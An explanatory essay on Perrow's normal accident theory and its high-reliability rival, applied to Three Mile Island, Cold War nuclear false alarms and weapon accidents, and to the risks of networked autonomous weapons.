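# Normal accident theory and tightly coupled military automation

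## Normal accident theory and its rival

Normal accident theory, which comes from the sociology of organizations, seeks to explain why some technologies have serious accidents even when people run them with care. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He traced the danger to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of the system can affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so that a change in one part affects others before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that where both are high, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, and that neither better training nor more safety equipment will rule that out.

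Most of Perrow's cases were civilian, such as power stations, chemical works, ships and aircraft. But his 2001 encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, also lists weapon systems among the technologies to which the theory applies. Armed forces have since begun to use weapons that choose their own targets, and they plan to connect sensors and weapons in fast networks. Whether such networks belong among Perrow's dangerous systems is an open question. A rival school, which studies what it calls high-reliability organizations, doubts that accidents are inevitable even in the dangerous systems.

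### Three Mile Island

The reactor that failed moved its heat through two loops of water. The primary loop carried water through the core, under high pressure to keep it liquid, and heated the secondary loop in the steam generators. Steam from the secondary loop drove the turbine. A tank on the primary loop, called the pressurizer, regulated the pressure with a cushion of steam above the water. A relief valve on top of the tank let steam out if the pressure rose too high.

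Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that worked some valves in a purification unit. Without feedwater, the turbine shut down within two seconds, as designed. The primary water could no longer shed its heat, so it expanded and the relief valve opened, also as designed. Eight seconds in, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produced about 6 percent of the earlier heat, which had to be removed.

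Emergency feedwater pumps started automatically but pumped against closed valves, perhaps left closed after a test two days earlier. Two lights on the control panel showed the valves' position, but a maintenance tag covered one and the operator missed the other. Meanwhile the relief valve, which should have closed again after thirteen seconds, stuck open. Its panel light showed only that the power holding it open had gone off, but the operators took this to mean the valve had shut.

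No gauge measured the water in the reactor vessel, because in normal running the vessel was always full, so the operators judged by the level in the pressurizer. As water boiled in the reactor, the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the core was losing its coolant. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since a plant without its steam cushion is hard to control and easy to damage. So when emergency pumps began pouring in about 1,000 gallons a minute, they shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, well above the 200°F that one emergency procedure gave as the sign of an open valve. But some valve there had been leaking slightly for a while, the pipe usually ran hot, and the shift supervisor attributed the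 reading to leftover heat.

More than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened, but did not restore the emergency water for most of another hour. Over half the core melted. The containment building held. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

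Perrow counted four failures, which Ohio University's *Book Review*, a course summary of the 1984 book, lists as the lost feedwater, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the light that wrongly showed it shut. Perrow wrote that three of the four had happened before and that the staff could easily have handled any of them alone. Together, the failures made no sense to the trained operators, who then made matters worse by doing what their training prescribed.

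The official inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, instead emphasized "human, institutional, and mechanical failures" and described the operators' training as deficient. Much supports that reading. Water had leaked into the same air lines at least twice before, and nobody had fixed the problem. The eight minutes without emergency feedwater, one of Perrow's four failures, had no significant effect on the outcome, except to distract people who were already confused. Perrow himself conceded that the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he claimed that an accident would eventually have happened even if it had. The accident alone cannot establish that claim, because it concerns a better-run plant than the one at Three Mile Island. The accident does show how failures combine, and how the combination can be hidden from the people at the controls.

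### What "normal" means

Perrow used "system accident" and "normal accident" interchangeably for an accident in which several failures interact in a way that designers and operators did not foresee. He distinguished it from a component failure accident, in which one or more parts fail in an expected sequence. When a dam gives way, for example, engineers understand what is happening, even if they cannot stop it. The distinction does not depend on the size of the disaster. Perrow reviewed the famous catastrophes of the years after his book, including the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, the gas release at Bhopal and the Chernobyl explosion, and concluded that none was a system accident because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each.

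The word "normal" has caused a lot of misunderstanding. Perrow used it for accidents that a system is capable of by its nature, however rarely they happen. As he put it, in a line quoted by Ohio University, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." By his figures, American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. He judged that about a tenth of these were accidents, meaning that the damage spread beyond a single part or unit to at least a whole subsystem, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were system accidents. That works out at some 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them harmless to anyone outside the plant.

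A catastrophe needs still more to go wrong. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years with the same potential to kill. Each time, some other condition for a catastrophe was missing. For example, the wind blew away from populated areas, or few people lived nearby. A long record without disaster is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The role of these other conditions also makes the theory hard to refute, since its supporters can attribute any decade without a disaster to luck.

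### Complexity, coupling and the chart

*Normal Accidents* opens with an everyday example. On the morning of a job interview, the applicant's coffee pot breaks, and the applicant gets locked out with the car keys still indoors. A neighbour would lend a car, but its generator has failed, and the buses are on strike. The applicant misses the interview, even though each failure was trivial and had a backup. Perrow attributes this to how the arrangements were connected, and he devotes most of his theory to identifying which systems are connected in ways that lead to such failures.

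Perrow's definitions, which HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes from the book, are fairly exact. A complex interaction is one in which a component can affect others "outside the normal production sequence", whether or not anyone designed it to. Tight coupling means "no slack or buffer or give between two items". He also listed indicators for recognizing each property in practice.

| Indicator | Complex interactions | Linear interactions |
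|---|---|---|
| Layout | Unrelated equipment sits close together | Equipment is spread out |
| Connections | One part serves several subsystems | Each part has its own connection |
| Subsystems | Interconnected | Separate |
| Substitution | Limited | Easy |
| Feedback loops | Many | Few |
| Controls | Many, affecting each other | Single-purpose and separate |
| Information | Indirect, so operators must infer | Direct |
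| Understanding of the process | Limited | Extensive |

| Indicator | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Impossible | Possible |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Changeable |
| Ways to reach the goal | One | Several |
| Slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Little | Available |
| Buffers and backups | Only those designed in | Others turn up by luck |
| Substitutes | Few, and designed in | Others turn up by luck |

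A part that serves several subsystems can cause common-mode failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail from one shared cause. For example, if a heat exchanger that cools one process by warming another breaks, it disturbs both, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island was a problem because it gave indirect information. Luck can help in a loosely coupled system because people can improvise a remedy after something breaks, but in a tightly coupled system the remedy must already exist, so a designer must have thought of the failure.

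A system can be at risk even if only a small share of its interactions are complex. The great majority of interactions in any system are linear. According to the summary from Ohio University, linear interactions make up perhaps 99 percent of the total in a safe system and 90 percent in a vulnerable one.

Perrow then placed systems on a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex along the horizontal axis and coupling running from loose to tight up the vertical axis. Nuclear plants are far into the complex, tightly coupled corner, and chemical plants, aircraft and space missions are in the same quarter. Dams are also tightly coupled, but their interactions are linear, so a failure spreads fast but in ways that people who understand dams expect. Universities are complex but loosely coupled. Many unplanned things happen in them, some of them welcome, but another teacher can cover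 for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision. The post office and most manufacturing are linear and loosely coupled, so the theory gives little reason to worry about them. The positions are Perrow's judgements, and there is dispute over whether anyone can measure the two axes well enough to test the theory.

A system's position on the chart can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules on separation and narrow air routes kept aircraft apart, and the jet engine is a simpler, more linear machine than the piston engine it replaced. Many systems remain complex and tightly coupled, despite the danger, because this makes them more efficient. A chemical plant saves fuel by using waste heat from one process in another. American utilities took a compact reactor design from the navy and scaled it up for economy, while Canadian reactors, reportedly more forgiving,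 were far less efficient. Perrow therefore advised that where a failure could kill hundreds at once, society should redesign the system to be more linear and more loosely coupled, cut it back, or give it up.

Perrow later qualified his theory. As the year 2000 approached, many feared that computers unable to handle the new date would bring each other down. Plenty of machines did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that his theory fits single, hard-wired systems best. Loosely joined systems with many alternative paths might recover in ways that no engineer had planned. This qualification matters a good deal for military networks, because they can be built either as hard-wired grids or as loose webs that can route around a failure.

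### Central control, local judgement

The theory is about organizations as much as machinery. In a tightly coupled system, things happen fast and in a fixed order, and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole. Such a system needs central control, with rules worked out in advance that operators follow without improvising. In a complex system, trouble begins with a small, odd combination of faults that no rule covers. Only the people close to the equipment have a chance of making sense of it, so they need the freedom to act on their own judgement. A dam can be run with central control and a university with local judgement, but a nuclear plant needs both at once. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for one organization to provide both.

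Three Mile Island illustrates the dilemma. The rule against filling the pressurizer was set centrally and was sound for the conditions it was meant for. The operators followed it in other conditions and left the core short of water. Yet a plant whose operators felt free to override such rules whenever the instruments looked strange would also be frightening. Perrow found that managers of risky systems tended to err towards centralization, since they like to keep power, but he granted that fast central responses had real advantages. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would reduce efficiency.

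Researchers of high-reliability organizations replied that some organizations run hazardous, complex technologies for long periods with very few serious accidents. Karlene Roberts, one of the school's founders, proposed that an organization qualifies as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. She and her colleagues studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the management of electricity grids, among others. They credited the good records to agreement on safety as a goal, a culture that combines central and local control, constant learning from mistakes, and ample redundancy, meaning extra parts, people or checks that can take over or object when another fails. If they are right, Perrow's dilemma is a management problem that is hard but solvable.

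Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), three MIT safety engineers, criticized both theories in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Against the high reliability researchers, they argued that air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart, so its record is weak evidence about systems that are complex and tightly coupled. That objection seems right as far as it goes, and Perrow had said much the same about air traffic. Against Perrow, they argued that he treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy, when engineers can also remove hazards, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Perrow himself recommended that kind of redesign, so the two sides disagree less than it sounds. In practice they differ over how often a simpler, more loosely coupled design can still do the job, which for a weapon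 usually includes being faster than the enemy.

### Degrees of autonomy in weapons

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that US policy classifies weapons by the human operator's role rather than by the machine's sophistication. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A supervised autonomous weapon also engages targets by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon needs human approval for each target or engagement. People in the field often describe these as having a human "out of", "on" and "in" the loop, respectively.

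Sources don't use these terms consistently. The Pentagon's governing directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, while other writers treat them as separate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely conflate the categories. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

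The risk of an accident depends on how soon each arrangement lets a person intervene after a weapon starts to go wrong. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for a Washington think tank, made this delay central to his account of risk. A semi-autonomous weapon stops and waits for approval, and that pause is slack in Perrow's sense. With a supervised weapon, the slack is the time left after the signal has travelled and the operator has noticed the fault, understood it and chosen a response. A fully autonomous weapon leaves no slack, because no one can intervene until its task is over. Scharre compared it to a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner learns whether it worked only on coming home.

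Scharre could still write that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". The exceptions were mostly supervised and defensive. The earlier version of the Department of Defense's directive allowed supervised weapons to protect crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for human gunners, provided that the weapons did not select people as targets.

By late 2026 that description was out of date. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that hit a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die in this way. The claim that AI identified the targets comes from a Ukrainian drone maker. In June 2026 Ukraine reportedly used autonomous Hornet drones against many targets in Mariupol, on the supply routes between Russia and Crimea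 (The Straits Times, *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine*, 2026). These weapons attack with nobody in a position to stop them, which goes well beyond the defensive uses that the older American rules were written for.

The evidence is firmer for a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026. Forensic analysis showed that the drone had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering people. This looks more like a component failure accident than a normal accident, because a single machine flew badly and there is no sign in Castellanos-Jankiewicz's account that several faults interacted. Perrow's theory is relevant to autonomous weapons mainly when many of them,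 with their sensors and commanders, act as one system.

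## What studies of nuclear weapons safety found about near-accidents

Armed forces had a networked system of this kind long before autonomous weapons. In 1972 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint command of the United States and Canada, began to link its warning systems so that a Soviet missile launch would show up within minutes at command posts across the country. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested Perrow's theory against the high-reliability school by studying this network and the associated nuclear weapons.

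### A hard case for Perrow

Sagan picked American nuclear forces because they seemed a likely place for Perrow's theory to fail. No American nuclear weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and no false warning had started a war. The forces were well funded, and their leaders knew how much harm a mistake could do. Military discipline also gave commanders far more control over their staff than managers at a power company have. If serious near-accidents kept happening in these forces, they would be much stronger evidence for the theory than problems at another badly run chemical plant.

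Sagan examined near-misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and how the organizations behaved before and after them. Counting catastrophes would not have been enough, because both theories are compatible with a record without one. In his summary of high-reliability theory, leaders who put safety first can achieve it with the help of backups, local initiative, constant training and learning from error. In Perrow's theory, safety competes with other goals, above all readiness for war, and backups make the system harder to understand. Perrow's theory also holds that crews cannot train for accidents nobody has imagined, and that people play down their mistakes to protect their careers.

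Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a series of close calls that the public had not known about. He concluded that Perrow's normal accident theory explained them better than its rival, high reliability theory.

### The Cuban crisis and the Thule crash

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American nuclear forces went to their highest alert of the Cold War. The alert helped cause several of Sagan's cases, because it put weapons and people into arrangements that nobody had tried.

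On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other airfields in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots had heard that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. The planes were already starting down the runway when someone from the command post drove out and signalled them to stop. The interceptors could only attack other aircraft, so they could not have struck the Soviet Union, but they might have met American bombers in the air.

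Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. A satellite had come over the horizon while they were running a test tape that simulated such a launch, and they mistook the combination for a real missile. The staff who normally warned them about passing satellites had other duties because of the crisis. NORAD had little time to do anything but wait. When nothing exploded, the operators checked again and found their mistake.

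Another case from the same week became public years after Sagan's book. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) describes four Soviet submarines that reached the Atlantic as the blockade of Cuba began, all with authority to launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow. American ships dropped small practice charges to make one of them surface. By later accounts, its captain mistook the charges for an attack and wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo, but a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to using the torpedo.

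The 1968 case began with a safeguard at Thule, an American air base in Greenland that had one of the large radars used to detect Soviet missiles. In 1960 a radar of this type in Greenland had picked up echoes from the Moon and reported an attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, worried instead about losing contact with Thule, because nobody would know whether the Soviets had destroyed the base or a cable had broken. So it kept a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs in the air nearby to check on the base.

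On 21 January 1968, foam cushions near a heating vent caught fire aboard the B-52 monitoring the base at Thule. The crew could not put the fire out and had only minutes to bail out, and the plane crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but the bombs' safety design prevented a nuclear explosion. Sagan asked what commanders would have seen if there had been one. They would have lost the radar, the phone lines and contact with the bomber at the same moment, just after sensors at the base reported a nuclear blast. The start of a surprise attack would have looked the same, so the bomber, a backup meant to prevent a false alarm, could have caused one. The Thule case is more speculative than the others because the nuclear explosion never happened and engineers had worked hard to make it improbable. Still, it is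 a good example of a connection that planners had overlooked.

### False attacks on NORAD's screens

By 1981 NORAD's warning system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. Staff tested new software on the same machines that handled live warnings. On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack spread from the test equipment to the live display, and the system automatically passed it on to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain. More than 200 missiles appeared to be on their way from submarines. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard.

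The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command also received data directly from satellites and radars, which showed nothing. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded a report on the incident that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Brown wrote that officers spotted contradictions within 60 seconds and that a conference of senior staff dismissed the attack in under six minutes. An air force history page, *November 9, 1979*, says it took eight minutes. Accounts differ more seriously on whether nuclear forces went on alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown wrote that no nuclear force raised its alert level. Brown was much closer to the event, though he also had reason to reassure the president.

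Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that nobody could reproduce the exact failure or tell whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. That is close to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. The newspaper story that someone had loaded the wrong tape still circulates, but it is too simple. In March 1980, after Brown had told Carter that such an incident could not recur, test data entered the live system as real twice more (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *NORAD False Events*, 1980). Staff caught the error quickly both times.

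The next failure had a different source, a 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In late May 1980 the chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they got their data by another route, and NORAD had no way of seeing what it was sending to the other command posts.

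On 28 May 1980, false missile warnings appeared for six seconds at two command posts, and nobody acted. False warnings appeared again on 3 June, shortly before 2:30 a.m. Washington time. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed that night from official records that disagree on some details.

| Minutes after the first false reading | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
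|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 2 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a first-level conference |
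| 24 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally rules out an attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated for the Senate and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that every command post had recognized the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and the command posts were receiving different numbers from one another. At one point the display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

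Ending the alarm took much longer than recognizing it as false. Everyone thought the data were wrong by the time the duty officer called the threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explained the call as a way to close the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, and he seems right, because such a conference triggered military precautions of its own. An aircraft took off even though no one at any command post believed there was a threat. The episode also lasted slightly longer than the half hour a Soviet land-based missile would have needed to arrive.

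Three days later NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. New software that was supposed to catch the error missed it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary, Brzezinski was first told of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. He believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he was a minute from phoning him when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive has dated this call to November 1979, and Kimball to June 1980. The call came at about three in the morning, which fits the June date, but Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which points to November.

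### Petrov's judgement

The best-known Soviet false alarm came in a much tenser year, just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) point out in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the United States was then preparing to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was running the bunker near Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. His computers reported one American launch and then several more, five in most accounts. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds and reached a satellite at an angle that made its software mistake the light for a rocket's flame.

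Petrov had only minutes. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles, and he did not trust the satellites. According to Physics Today, ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. His distrust was well informed. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the satellite system, which had gone into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

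Stanislav Petrov made a brave decision that helped to stop a false alarm from going further, but it is much less clear that he stopped a war. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* probably overstates his role in crediting him with a decision that may have saved the world, on the understanding that Soviet protocol called for retaliation. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more levels of command stood between Petrov's bunker and any decision to retaliate. Soviet forces were also organized to absorb an attack and then strike back, so leaders would most likely have waited for explosions on Soviet soil.

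### What a near-miss proves

Officials never agreed on what the American false alarms showed. After the November 1979 alarm, Brown wrote that the system "corrects errors" before they can build up dangerously, and Brzezinski told Carter that Brown considered the system vindicated. After the June 1980 alarms, Brown admitted in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that they had further weakened his confidence in the computers, though not in the people who monitored them. Hart and Goldwater denied outright that the country had been close to nuclear war. The GAO, Congress's audit office, later told a congressional committee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

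According to Hart and Goldwater, in 1979 and the first half of 1980 the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference, which brings in the president. A high-reliability researcher could fairly call this a working filter, run by people who practised every day.

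But nearly all of that practice was on easy cases. Four successes out of four are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The true rate was surely far lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from knowing how the safeguards worked, not from such a small count.

Sagan therefore asked what else could have gone wrong at the same time. As the National Security Archive summarizes his argument, a false alert during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis might have led more nervous officers to launch bombers, or worse. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip failure that led bomber crews to start their engines, the Soviets fired four submarine missiles in an exercise. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible landing area of one missile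 included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

Newer archival releases add to the list of near-accidents. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents a false report on 3 October 1979 that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. The radar had picked up a spent rocket falling out of orbit. Odom later wrote that he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

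The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that tension was fairly low in 1979, which helped people to doubt the screens. Yet people also caught the errors in 1962 and 1983, which were among the tensest years of the Cold War. This is the sceptics' best evidence. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945. He concluded that the people in charge had nearly always been careful and that luck does not explain the outcome. By contrast, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, a review for the London think tank Chatham House, counted at least 13 cases of near-use since 1962 and gave much of the credit to luck and to individuals who used their own judgement.

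The two reviews differ partly over what counts as a close call. If an officer has the authority and the data to reject a false alarm, and does so, Tertrais can say the system worked. Lewis and colleagues can reply that another officer might have followed the checklist. Nobody can test that by repeating the event with a different officer, and the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* is probably right that we do not really know why there has never been a nuclear war.

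The cases support the complexity half of Perrow's theory very well. A test tape combined with a satellite, a line check had the format of an attack warning, and a bomber on watch for false alarms could have caused one. The designers seem not to have anticipated any of these combinations. The evidence for the other half, tight coupling, is more mixed. In most of the cases someone found time to intervene, but the Moorestown operators discovered their mistake only after the predicted moment of impact. At Thule the crew could not stop the fire, and the bombs' safety design prevented a nuclear explosion. In a near-miss, by definition, the failure stopped spreading, so a list of near-misses cannot show how often failures spread too fast for people to stop them.

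Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that war plans of the late 1970s reduced the time for intervening by adding an option to launch while an attack was still under way, without waiting for confirmation that warheads had landed.

Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable is also open to challenge. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) called the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, blaming faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD later spent $16 million moving its testing to a separate site, and gave the line check its own format. These remedies were sensible but came only after the failures. They removed the two known ways harmless activity could trigger an attack warning, but the report expected unusual missile tracks to keep causing false alerts because no system can cover every exception.

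The high-reliability researchers objected to the role Sagan had given them. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, credits him with starting the debate and labelling their theory "optimistic" and Perrow's "pessimistic". An academic journal devoted a special issue to the dispute in 1994. In his reply, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, Todd La Porte, who led the high-reliability group at Berkeley, protested that his group had never promised that good management would prevent all accidents. He said it had described how a few unusual organizations ran dangerous technology so well, and he saw the two lines of research as complementary. In his own article, Sagan argued for a more political theory of safety, one that considers competing interests inside an organization.

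La Porte had a point, which limits both what Sagan's test can refute and what the high-reliability studies can establish. Bourrier explains that the group chose its organizations because they already performed well, and never set out to check a larger sample. Such research can show that excellent performance is possible, but not how likely a new drone force is to achieve it.

### From warnings to weapons

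NORAD's network automated attack detection and warning but left every use of force to people. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the automatic or nearly automatic responses were mild and reversible. Crews started engines and then shut them down, and a command plane took off and landed. In a network of autonomous weapons, a false target could lead directly to an attack. Such networks are meant to remove the slack between warning and weapon use, which kept the earlier false alarms from leading to an attack.

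Keeping a person in the decision process may help less than it seems. Podvig stresses that on 3 June 1980 officers had direct sensor data showing no attack and still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. He argues that if an AI system had instead produced a sophisticated picture of the situation, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system produced it. Petrov is an encouraging counterexample, but he had worked on the software himself, and few operators of a purchased system will have done that.

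Nuclear history is a poor guide to how often automated forces will fail. The cases are few, and researchers know about them because they were alarming. A drone network would also run under very different conditions, with far more engagements and much less at stake in each. The most important difference is that no Soviet or American attack ever came, so every alarm was false and an officer who doubted his screen was always right. Air defence crews in a war with nightly missile and drone attacks face mostly real alarms, and if they wait to be sure, people may die.

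## Weapons that must always work when ordered and never otherwise

An air defence crew can fail by shooting at something harmless or by holding fire during a real attack, and precautions against one mistake tend to make the other more likely. Nuclear specialists call their version of this conflict the always/never dilemma, because a weapon must always work when properly ordered and never otherwise. The phrase comes from Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University. Sagan adopted it and wrote, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that military commands had been "asked to do the impossible".

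In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to a Senate committee, Feaver (2017) explained why nuclear weapons must always work when ordered and never otherwise. An enemy that believed a surprise attack could disable American nuclear forces would have a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. But even one accidental or unauthorized explosion could set off an escalation that threatens civilization. According to Sandia Lab News (2013), engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, started from this always/never premise when they designed a new kind of safety switch in the 1960s.

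### Codes, crews and delegated authority

A permissive action link is a lock that blocks arming until someone enters a code. It keeps a thief from using a stolen bomb, but it also keeps the bomb's own crew from using it if the enemy destroys the headquarters that holds the code. Feaver calls this kind of outcome failing "impotent" rather than merely failing safe. Missile and submarine crews also depend on distant headquarters, because they need a code from outside before they can launch, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook.

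The two-person rule requires at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. This protects against sabotage and mistakes by tired technicians, but it requires more trained staff, and work stops if one of the pair is missing.

Delegating launch authority, by contrast, makes it more likely that weapons can be fired when needed. If a president authorizes commanders in advance to fire in certain circumstances, an enemy cannot disable the force by killing the president. But more people can start a nuclear war, including, in Feaver's words, "someone confused in the fog of battle". The Soviet submarines off Cuba in 1962 carried this risk.

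A safeguard may also achieve less in practice than on paper. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tight restrictions from above make it hard for subordinates to do their jobs, so they find workarounds that their superiors don't know about or fully understand. Official reviews of nuclear command found problems with rules and people more often than with hardware.

### Goldsboro, Damascus and bombs that fail safe

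Until the late 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear material separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Designers then began sealing the material inside the weapon, which made bombs quicker to use but made safety depend on switches. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver's engineer's history of bomb safety, explains how weak some of these switches were. A small motor turned the bomb's "ready/safe" switch when it received 28 volts from the aircraft, and a short circuit could supply the same voltage. Other devices allowed arming only after they sensed the right acceleration or air pressure, but a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft can go through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

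On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One broke up when it hit the ground, and the other came down by parachute with little damage. The accident had damaged or activated three of the second bomb's four safety mechanisms, and only the ready/safe switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the case in 1969, called it a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He pointed out that other bombs had flown with this switch in the armed position because of shorted wires or human error, so the fact that it held at Goldsboro did not show that the safeguards were reliable. Goldsboro is also a clear case of common-mode failure, because one accident defeated several safeguards that were supposed to back each other up.

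The accident at Damascus, Arkansas, on 19 September 1980 began when a repairman doing routine maintenance in a Titan II missile silo dropped a heavy wrench socket. The socket fell about 70 feet, bounced against the missile and made a pressurized fuel tank leak. Eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded and killed one person. The air force recovered the warhead intact, without any radioactive contamination, so the weapon had met the requirement never to detonate without an order. But the requirement that it always work when ordered had helped create the danger, because the missile stood fuelled in its silo so that its crew could launch it at short notice.

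Some in the armed forces opposed safety devices because each one is another part that can fail and turn the weapon into a dud. The US Army objected for this reason when Sandia proposed sensing devices for missile warheads in the late 1950s. In 1990, more than 20 years after engineers first recommended the modern safety design, only half the American stockpile had it.

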